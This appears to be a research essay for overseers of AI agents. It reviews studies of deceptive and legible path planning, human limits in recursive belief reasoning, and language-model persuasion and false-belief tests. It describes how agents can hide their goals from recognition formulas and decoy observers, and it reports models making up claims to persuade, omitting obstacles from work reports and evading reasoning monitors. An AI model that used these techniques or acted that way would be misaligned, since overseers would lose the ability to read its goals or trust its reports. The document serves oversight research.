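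Suppose an agent on an open grid is secretly heading for R, 6 steps north and 4 east of its starting point. The only other possible destination is D, a decoy 6 steps north and 4 west. Each is 10 steps away. The shortest route to R takes 10 steps whether or not the agent first steps east, so the difference is 0. The shortest route to D takes 12 steps if the agent first steps east and 10 if it doesn't, so the difference is 2. If the agent does step east, the overseer therefore concludes that R is more likely.

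*Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) uses a simpler formula that gives almost the same probabilities. It takes the distance from the agent's current position to a goal and subtracts the distance from the start to that goal. After one step east, this gives 9 − 10 = −1 for R and 11 − 10 = 1 for D. A step north would have brought the agent closer to both, leaving them equally likely. The formula ignores how the agent reached its current position, so an overseer can calculate the probabilities for the whole map in advance. An agent that knows she uses this formula can do the same.

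| Route to R | Steps | Last point at which R is not the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| East 4, then north 6 | 10 | the start |
| North 6, then east 4 | 10 | 4 steps before R |
| To D, then east 8 | 18 | 4 steps before R |

Masters and Sardina call any step deceptive if the real goal is not the single most probable one. In the terms used here, the route straight north is concealment, because the overseer cannot tell which goal is more likely. The route through D is deception, because she comes to think the agent is going to D. A person would probably become suspicious when the agent walked past D without stopping, but the formula still favours D until the agent is halfway from D to R.

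No route can hide R for longer than this. Masters and Sardina prove that each goal has a radius within which it is always the most probable. With one decoy on an open grid, the radius is half of (distance from R to D + distance from the start to R − distance from the start to D), which here is (8 + 10 − 10)/2 = 4. With several decoys, the radius is the smallest of the values calculated for each decoy. An overseer who needs less warning than this radius gives can therefore wait.

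She may also be able to increase the radius by changing the layout. If R and D were 6 blocks east and west instead of 4, the radius would be 6. Sarah Keren and colleagues study such changes under the name goal recognition design. Masters and Sardina warn that these changes can also help the agent, because a clearer layout lets it pretend earlier that it is heading for the decoy.

### What it costs to mislead the observer

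Hiding the destination doesn't lengthen the route in this example, because the route north is a shortest route to both goals. On maps with obstacles and more candidates, it usually does. Masters and Sardina tested 50 problems on maps from video games, with three decoys added to each. At several points before the agent came within the radius, they checked how often the real goal was still hidden, meaning that it was not the single most likely candidate.

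| Route | Average length | Hidden after 10% | Hidden after 50% | Hidden after 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 215.9 | 78% | 40% | 22% |
| Through a point on the edge of the radius | 245.2 | 92% | 76% | 62% |
| Through the same point, avoiding every giveaway position | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| To a decoy first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An agent could hide its destination all the way to the radius by travelling 15% further. Going to a decoy first made the route 74% longer. Finding the best hidden routes took thousands of times as long as finding the shortest ones, mainly because the program recalculated the probabilities at every position. Computing a map of these probabilities in advance would remove much of this difference. Agents can also learn to hide their destination. In *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, Fatemi,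 Suttle and Sadler (2024) trained agents that did so in new settings without further training.

In *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, Price, Pereira and colleagues (2023) extended the idea from routes to other plans. Their agents crossed a grid with keys and padlocks, stacked lettered blocks into words, or delivered packages by truck and plane. Each kind of task had ten problems, each with three candidate goals. Two goal-recognition programs ranked the candidates as the plan unfolded. The better one also used landmarks, which are facts that must become true in every plan for a goal, such as having the key to a locked room. The table gives the share of the plan during which each program failed to rank the real goal first.

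| Task | Plan | Average cost | Basic program wrong | Program with landmarks wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with keys | cheapest | 6.8 | 72% | 31% |
| | decoy first | 14.0 | 92% | 83% |
| Blocks | cheapest | 8.0 | 54% | 33% |
| | decoy first | 17.7 | 87% | 79% |
| Deliveries | cheapest | 13.7 | 44% | 40% |
| | decoy first | 21.3 | 90% | 91% |

Landmarks helped a lot on the grid when the agent took an optimal plan, but much less when it went for a decoy first. In the delivery task, they made no difference to the decoy plans. A random guess among three goals is wrong only 67% of the time, so an overseer facing these decoy plans would have been right more often by guessing than by trusting either program.

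Decoys greatly increased plan cost, but some tricks that increased it less also worked. In one, the agent first heads for a situation that is not far from either the real goal or the goal nearest the start. In the delivery task, this added only 17% to the plan cost and raised the share of the plan during which the programs were wrong to 69% and 54%.

Price and colleagues count an action as deceptive only if it is not part of any optimal plan for the real goal. By this measure, the route straight north to R contains no deception, although it hides the destination for as long as possible. Such routes are also the hardest to counter with a better recognition program. Price and colleagues mention a method by Anagha Kulkarni and others in which the agent starts with the same actions whatever its goal. While the actions are the same, no observer can infer the goal from them, however good her model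 of the agent.

### An observer that learns

An observer that sees the same trick many times should get better at recognising it. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* across 400 trips on grid maps with obstacles and five possible destinations, and repeated the experiment 100 times. The observer was a neural network that had been trained on honest shortest routes. On each trip it saw roughly the first half of the route and gave a probability for each destination. The observer then learned the true destination and updated its model, while the agent learned the observer's probabilities.

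Cao and colleagues compared five agents:

- an honest agent that takes the shortest route;
- an agent from *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), which keeps its destination ambiguous to an observer that does not learn;
- a later version of this agent from Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, which does not need a model of its environment;
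- a "naive" agent that adjusts its behaviour after every trip, using the observer's latest probabilities;
- Deceptive Meta Planning (DeMP), their own method, which does the same but also revises the starting point for these adjustments after every second trip.

The 2021 agent did well at first, because the observer had seen only honest routes. But its routes hardly varied, and the observer soon learned to recognise them. The naive agent also did worse over time, because it always adapted to the observer as it had been on the previous trip. By the end, the observer identified the destination early in the trip for every agent except DeMP, which kept changing its routes. DeMP's routes were slightly longer than the other agents'.

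DeMP's training rewards it when the observer gives a low probability to the true destination and when the five probabilities are nearly equal. It therefore aims mainly to hide the true destination, not to make the observer believe in a particular false one. Cao and colleagues argue that DeMP succeeds because it anticipates how the observer will learn, but their proof relies on second-order terms, and the program uses an approximation that omits at least some of them. The experiment shows that DeMP works better than the other methods, but not that anticipation is the reason.

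In most of this research, the observer only watches. Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* that the existing methods do not apply when the observer can interfere with the agent. Cao and colleagues included one test with interference, in which pirates chased the agent by heading for whichever destination the observer thought most likely. The pirates caught every type of agent more often as the observer gained experience, though the increase was slowest for DeMP.

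Two features of the experiment would often differ in practice. The agent learns the observer's exact probabilities after every trip, which a sensible overseer would keep secret. The observer always learns the true destination, whereas an overseer who approves a defective dataset may never find out about the defect. The observer also makes only one small update per trip, so the experiment doesn't show how well DeMP would work against a faster learner.

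### Plans that make their goal clear

The same methods can help an observer. In legible planning, the agent chooses a plan that makes its goal easy to infer. On the open grid, an agent going to R would walk east first, which gives the observer evidence for R from the first step without lengthening the path.

Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, tested this in nine kinds of planning problem, with four candidate goals each. Their program generates up to 200 different plans for the real goal and picks the one whose steps, on average, leave the observer most certain of that goal. A penalty on cost can keep the plan short. The table compares the chosen plan with the lowest-cost plan for four of the nine kinds.

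| Problem | Legibility, no penalty | Cost, no penalty | Legibility, small penalty | Cost, small penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | × 3.08 | × 3.21 | × 1.43 | × 1.17 |
| Blocks | × 2.44 | × 6.24 | × 1.24 | × 2.54 |
| Kitchen tasks | × 1.43 | × 1.26 | × 1.16 | × 1.11 |
| Intrusion detection | × 1.00 | × 1.00 | × 1.00 | × 1.00 |

How much an agent can reveal through its actions therefore depends heavily on the task, and also on how much the observer sees. In the delivery problems, the gain in legibility without a penalty fell from a factor of 3.08 to 1.15 when the observer missed 80% of the actions and their details.

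A legible plan has to be clear to the observer, who may have a different picture of the situation. Persiani and Hellström describe a rescue robot whose commander has a map without obstacles. The robot crosses difficult ground to avoid heading towards rooms that the commander might mistake for its destination. To do this, it needs a second-order belief, which is an estimate of what the commander believes about its goal.

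A deceptive agent needs the same kind of belief. On the way to D, an agent secretly going to R behaves just like one that wants to show that it is going to D, so behaviour that seems easy to read is weak evidence of honesty. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2020) presents planners that make a goal clear to cooperative observers while hiding it from adversaries.

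Requiring legible plans can still make deception take more steps. Suppose the overseer sends the agent to D and requires the clearest route, which goes 4 blocks west before turning north. An agent whose secret goal is R could otherwise go straight north and reach it in 10 steps. If it follows the required route for the first 4 blocks, it needs 18 steps.

### Goals and actions that the observer does not know about

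These experiments are useful for comparing recognition programs or agents on the same problems. Their error rates do not apply to an overseer of a real agent, partly because the tasks are small. In the experiments by Price and colleagues, the lowest-cost plans had average costs of only about 7 to 14, with most actions having a cost of 1. The observers also start with a list of three to five goals that always includes the real one.

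If the list is incomplete, an agent can mislead the overseer without trying. Suppose she does not know about R, and her list contains D and another place, E, which is 6 blocks north and 6 east. The agent takes a shortest route to R, going east and then north. When it arrives, it is 2 steps from E and 8 from D, so the formula gives 2 − 12 = −10 for E and 8 − 10 = −2 for D. She is confident that it is going to E until it stops at R. She cannot use the radius to anticipate this, because she can calculate it only for goals she knows about.

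An unknown action can do as much damage as an unknown goal. Suppose R is on the overseer's list of possible goals, but the agent knows of a tunnel that leads from D to R in one step. It can walk to D by the most legible route and reach R one step later. The overseer expected to see it coming from 4 steps away, because she had calculated that R was 8 steps from D. Similarly, an AI agent could use a forgotten access permission to release a dataset that she believes it has no way to release.

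## Tests of people and language models

The planners in those experiments misled observers because researchers gave them that goal and a method for reaching it. Other agents pose the same problem only if they can work out for themselves how to change somebody's beliefs, and an overseer is worst off if the agents can follow longer chains of beliefs about beliefs than she can. Psychologists have tested how long a chain people can follow. Since 2025, researchers have also tested whether language models can act to change somebody's beliefs, which is a different skill from answering questions about those beliefs.

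### How many levels people follow

In *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks* (2015), O'Grady and colleagues showed 66 students four filmed stories with beliefs nested up to seven deep. After each story, the students watched pairs of short scenes and chose the one that fitted the story. One fourth-level pair differed only in whether Stephen knows that Elaine knows that Bernard feels she doesn't know him well. The students were right about 90% of the time. They did about as well at level seven as at level one, although they became less confident.

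Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?* that questions like these make people look better at this kind of reasoning than they are, because someone who follows only part of the chain often gets the right answer. For example, they shortened a nine-level question from an older test from either end to make 16 simpler questions, and 14 of these have the same answer as the full one. They report similar problems in more than half of the questions in that test and in the one by O'Grady and colleagues.

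They therefore wrote stories in which stopping early usually leads to a wrong answer. In one, a child's drawing is moved several times while different family members watch. At the end, Gran thinks it is in the study. Dad heard only an earlier plan, so he thinks Gran thinks it is in the kitchen. Mum left before that, so she thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks it is under the car. The test question adds two more people, Mary and Peter, to the chain before Mum, which makes five levels. Readers could look at the story while they answered.

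| Questions | People analysed | Level | Wrong answers | Wrong answers from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filmed scenes | 66 | 1 to 7 | about 10% | 50% |
| Older written stories | 66 | 5 | 20% | 86% |
| New stories, same people | 66 | 5 | 83% | 86% |
| New stories, second group | 30 | 5 | 85% | 86% |
| New stories, with help and a bonus | 30 | 5 | 55% | 86% |

The people in the last row could earn £10 for getting everything right, and they worked up to the fifth level one step at a time. Even so, a majority answered correctly on both stories only at the first two levels. The exact figures mean little because there were only two stories. At level five, for example, the group got 63% right on one story and 27% on the other.

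The difficulty may come partly from the number of possible beliefs. In hide-and-seek with two players and two hiding places, there are four possible first-level beliefs, and the number doubles with each further level, reaching 64 at level five. With three players, it quadruples with each level, from 6 at level one to 1,536 at level five.

People also use few levels of reasoning in games. In a standard experiment, everybody chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and chooses 33. A player who expects the others to choose 33 chooses 22, and so on down to 0, the equilibrium. Wilson and colleagues, summarising results from a variety of economic games, write that people most often reason at one or two levels. Groups have averaged four or five levels only in exceptional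 cases, when the players had strong analytical skills or could win a lot.

Playing a game at a low level does not prove that someone can't reason further. Somebody who can reason to level ten should still name 22 if she thinks everyone else will name 33. However, these findings support Rubinstein's doubt that real players would follow his argument through 17 messages.

An overseer who relies on unaided judgment should therefore not count on following more than two levels. Two are enough for "the agent believes that I believe the data are sound", but "the agent believes I don't know that it knows about the defect" has three. She can follow more levels with pen and paper, or let a computer track the beliefs if it can handle the record.

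### Persuading a listener who volunteers nothing

Language models do well on written versions of the Sally–Anne task, but a model can pass it by learning that people look for things where they last saw them. Slight changes to such stories have made models much less accurate. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, wanted a test in which the player has to use another person's beliefs to change what that person does.

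In the game MindGames, a persuader wants a listener to choose proposal A out of three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged each of three things, such as the safety of AI systems, the speed of their development and public trust in them, which makes nine facts in total. The persuader knows all nine, while the listener lacks four and at first prefers C. The listener will switch to A if it learns two particular facts, but will choose B if it learns everything. To win, the persuader therefore has to reveal some facts and withhold others.

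The listener is a program that always picks the best proposal given what it knows. It answers questions about what it knows and likes but never volunteers anything. The persuader sees this information from the start in the "revealed" condition and has to ask for it in the "hidden" condition.

A persuader who states facts at random rarely wins. Of the nine facts, two are needed, two spoil the result and five are harmless. Stating six facts at random, with possible repeats, wins with probability (7/9)⁶ × [1 − 2(6/7)⁶ + (5/7)⁶], or about 7.5%. The first factor is the chance of avoiding both spoilers, and the second is the chance of then including both needed facts. Stating more or fewer facts lowers the probability.

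The 2025 study tested 124 people and five language models. In the revealed condition, OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest reasoning model among them, won 78% of its games, compared with 22% for people. In the hidden condition, people won 29%, 11 percentage points more than o1-preview.

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with o3, a later OpenAI model, and then replaced the program with human listeners. In the second experiment the listeners played a role with assigned preferences, and in the third they followed their own.

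| Listener | Condition | People won | o3 won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Program | revealed | 22% | 65% |
| Person playing a role | hidden | 34% | 51% |
| Person playing a role | revealed | 35% | 66% |
| Person with own preferences | hidden | 37% | 43% |
| Person with own preferences | revealed | 54% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out what the listener knew. It asked fewer questions per game than people did (4.7 vs. 6.1) and disclosed about twice as many facts (5.3 vs. 2.5). In one transcript, it opened by praising A for speeding up development and raising public trust, but the listener disliked both. When o3 learned this, it claimed that A's effect on safety was about three times as large as the other effects, although the game doesn't assign sizes to effects. The program ignored this claim, but a person might not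 have.

With human listeners, o3 won more often than people did, though the difference was statistically significant only in the revealed condition. It asked hardly any questions, just 0.4 per game in the hidden condition of the role-play. Moore and colleagues also calculated that if the program had heard the same facts as the human listeners in the hidden condition, it would have chosen the persuader's proposal in only 2% of games, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. Like o3, people mostly persuaded each other without planning around what the listener knew.

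It is less clear how much of this was harmful persuasion. Human listeners often volunteered information, and when two proposals seemed equally good to them, they could choose the one the persuader wanted, which the program never did. In 19% of the role-play games, the listener ended up with a better proposal than the program would have picked, and never with a worse one. The figures are also uncertain, because the 94% comes from 18 games and the third experiment excluded more than half of its games, in which the listener's first choice did not match the preferences inferred from a survey.

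Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 relies on associations between what people say and what persuades them, while people can also reason about how beliefs cause behaviour. They acknowledge that o3 may instead have failed because of weak multi-step planning or limited working memory, or because it usually interacts with more cooperative partners. o3's score in the revealed condition suggests that it could usually work out which facts to disclose, but went wrong in finding out what the listener knew.

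An overseer can easily lose that protection, because an agent that works for her can often read her instructions, her comments on earlier reports and the logs she receives. This puts the agent closer to the revealed condition, where o3 did far better than people. She is better protected if she keeps her checks secret and volunteers as little information as the program did.

### Creating a false belief without saying anything

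An agent can also change people's beliefs by controlling what they see. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (June 2026), Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues reversed the Sally–Anne task. They gave a model a list of goals and let it move people and objects between rooms. One goal was that Olivia should be in the cafeteria, believing that a laptop is in the break room when it is in the reception. To achieve this, the model would take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to the reception.

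The 600 tasks were made from 120 sets of goals in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception. The goals included beliefs up to the second order. Six models attempted every task, and 40 people attempted 15 each in a click-and-drag version. For each task, the models also answered questions about a story in which the goals had been met. The table shows the share of tasks passed.

| | Creating true beliefs | Creating false beliefs | Answering questions, false beliefs |
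|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89% | 55% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 0.2% | 10% |

Everybody starts in the same room and sees whatever happens there, so creating a true belief takes little planning. Creating a false one requires keeping somebody from seeing a change, and the two Haiku models managed this once in 880 attempts. Slater and colleagues consider the greater difficulty of creating false beliefs a good sign for safety. But the difference between creating true and false beliefs is only 8 points for GPT-5, compared with 34 for people.

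The middle three models were much better at answering questions about false beliefs than at creating such beliefs. GPT-5 created the required beliefs in 74 tasks where it got at least one question wrong, and failed to create them in 62 tasks where it answered every question correctly. An overseer therefore cannot conclude from a model's wrong answers about beliefs that it is unable to manipulate them.

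The tasks leave out most of what makes deceiving an overseer difficult. The characters go wherever the model sends them and never become suspicious. The model also receives an explicit goal of creating a false belief, so the results don't show when it would pursue such a goal unprompted. The human comparison is limited because it covers only people who had passed two practice tasks, and each task had only one human attempt.

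### Knowing what a partner knows and using it

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, May 2026), a benchmark, seems to suggest the opposite. It puts teams of agents in a simulated house. Each agent can enter only some rooms, has private information and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might have to open a fridge and make sure that a teammate elsewhere knows it is open. The team passes if everything in the house ends up in the required state. Separately, the agents answer questions about what their teammates know.

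The benchmark has 300 tasks, half of them labelled "hard". Seven models, including GPT-5.4, o3 and two Gemini models, attempted tasks three times each. On the hard tasks, the models answered 45% of the belief questions correctly on average but succeeded in only about 5% of attempts, and no model completed any task all three times. Juneja and colleagues had first checked that agents could do each task when every agent had all the information, so most failures should come from difficulty handling differences in what each agent knows.

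The gap on the hard tasks is partly due to how they were made. An AI agent wrote them after seeing examples, 90% of which were tasks that current models had failed. For the standard tasks, 80% of the examples were failed tasks. On these standard tasks, the best models did better at acting than at answering questions. Gemini-Flash completed 42.5% of attempts and answered 27.5% of the questions correctly. The study includes no human comparison. Three models had incomplete runs, and the study counted their missing attempts as failures.

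Requiring success in all three attempts is a reasonable standard for a household robot but the wrong one for an overseer, because a deceptive agent may need to succeed only once. The models completed 10% to 22.5% of the tasks in the hard half at least once in three attempts.

Juneja and colleagues also examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 to poor coordination of knowledge. In seven, an agent had a fact that a partner needed but passed it on only after the partner had guessed wrong. In eight, an agent did its part of the job but never made sure that the teammate who needed to know about it knew. Many of the tasks were fully cooperative, so agents in them had nothing to gain from keeping a partner ignorant.

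### Shortcuts, and models that are already old

Critics of belief tests for language models object that a model can pass many of them without representing anybody's beliefs. Creating a false belief in the rooms game often takes only a fixed recipe of showing somebody the object, sending her away and moving it. Slater and colleagues accept that shortcuts may explain some of their results. The setting should not affect a model that reasons only about who has seen what, but their models' scores varied more between settings than people's did, although the goals were the same. Across the models, the odds of passing were 29% higher in a hotel than in a government building and 27% lower at a wedding reception.

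MindGames does the most to block such shortcuts. The listener's knowledge and preferences change from game to game, so no single pitch works, and the listener is a program that ignores rhetoric. These measures work only in the hidden condition, because in the revealed condition, Moore and colleagues note, a persuader can succeed by matching the facts it has to the listener's stated preferences. The partial chains in the story tests show that people take shortcuts too.

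An agent that uses a shortcut that works misleads the overseer as much as one that plans, but the difference matters when she tries to predict what the agent will do next. She cannot distinguish the two kinds of agent by a high score on familiar tasks. An agent that follows a shortcut will probably fail where the shortcut does not apply, such as in a room with a hidden camera, whereas one that reasons about what she can see may find another way to deceive her.

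The models tested are also older than those in use in December 2026. MindGames tested a version of o3 from April 2025, and the rooms game study tested a version of GPT-5 from August 2025. EnactToM tested GPT-5.4, which is newer but still precedes the GPT-6 models. None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, currently the strongest public models.

Progress between the tested models was uneven. In the rooms game, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, passed 0.2% of the false-belief tasks, while GPT-5 passed 80%. In the hidden condition of MindGames, o3 did no better than o1-preview. Current models can probably do what the older ones could, but the older models' failures are only weak evidence that current models would fail.

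### An obstacle missing from the report

Each of these tests gave the model a task that depended on someone else's beliefs. Reports on current systems give some idea of what models leave out in ordinary work. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file.

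A reader who never hears about the missing file may approve incomplete work. By the test of intention used for the false report, the model intended her ignorance if it would have been willing to mention the file had it been guaranteed that she would stay unaware of the problem. The omission alone does not show whether it did. The model may expect her to reject the work if she finds out. It may have learned in training that reports without obstacles score higher, like the agent that learned to hide error messages, and have no view about this reader. Or it may misjudge what she needs to hear, as the agents in the simulated house did.

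An experiment could separate some of these explanations by varying what the reader already knows. For example, the model's input could show in half of the trials that she has read the error log.

- A model that leaves out the obstacle to keep her ignorant no longer has a reason to, so it should mention the missing file more often in these trials.
- A considerate reporter should mention it less often, because she already knows.
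- A model that reports carelessly, or from a habit learned in training, should mention it about equally often in both halves.

A rise would therefore be evidence of a plan about her knowledge. Such an experiment works only if the model does not detect that it is being tested, and that is becoming harder to ensure. According to OpenAI's system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

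OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. This is consistent with poor reporting, since a model that misjudged what to include would improve once told. But a model that left out obstacles to gain approval might also start mentioning them if the instructions suggested that the reader would look for them. Poor reporting is the simpler explanation because it does not require the model to plan around what the reader knows, but it would take an experiment to tell the two apart.

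An overseer can reduce the risk without knowing the cause by requiring agents, in every report, to list the obstacles they met or state that there were none. An agent that does not mention the missing file then has to make a false statement, which the overseer can check against the log.
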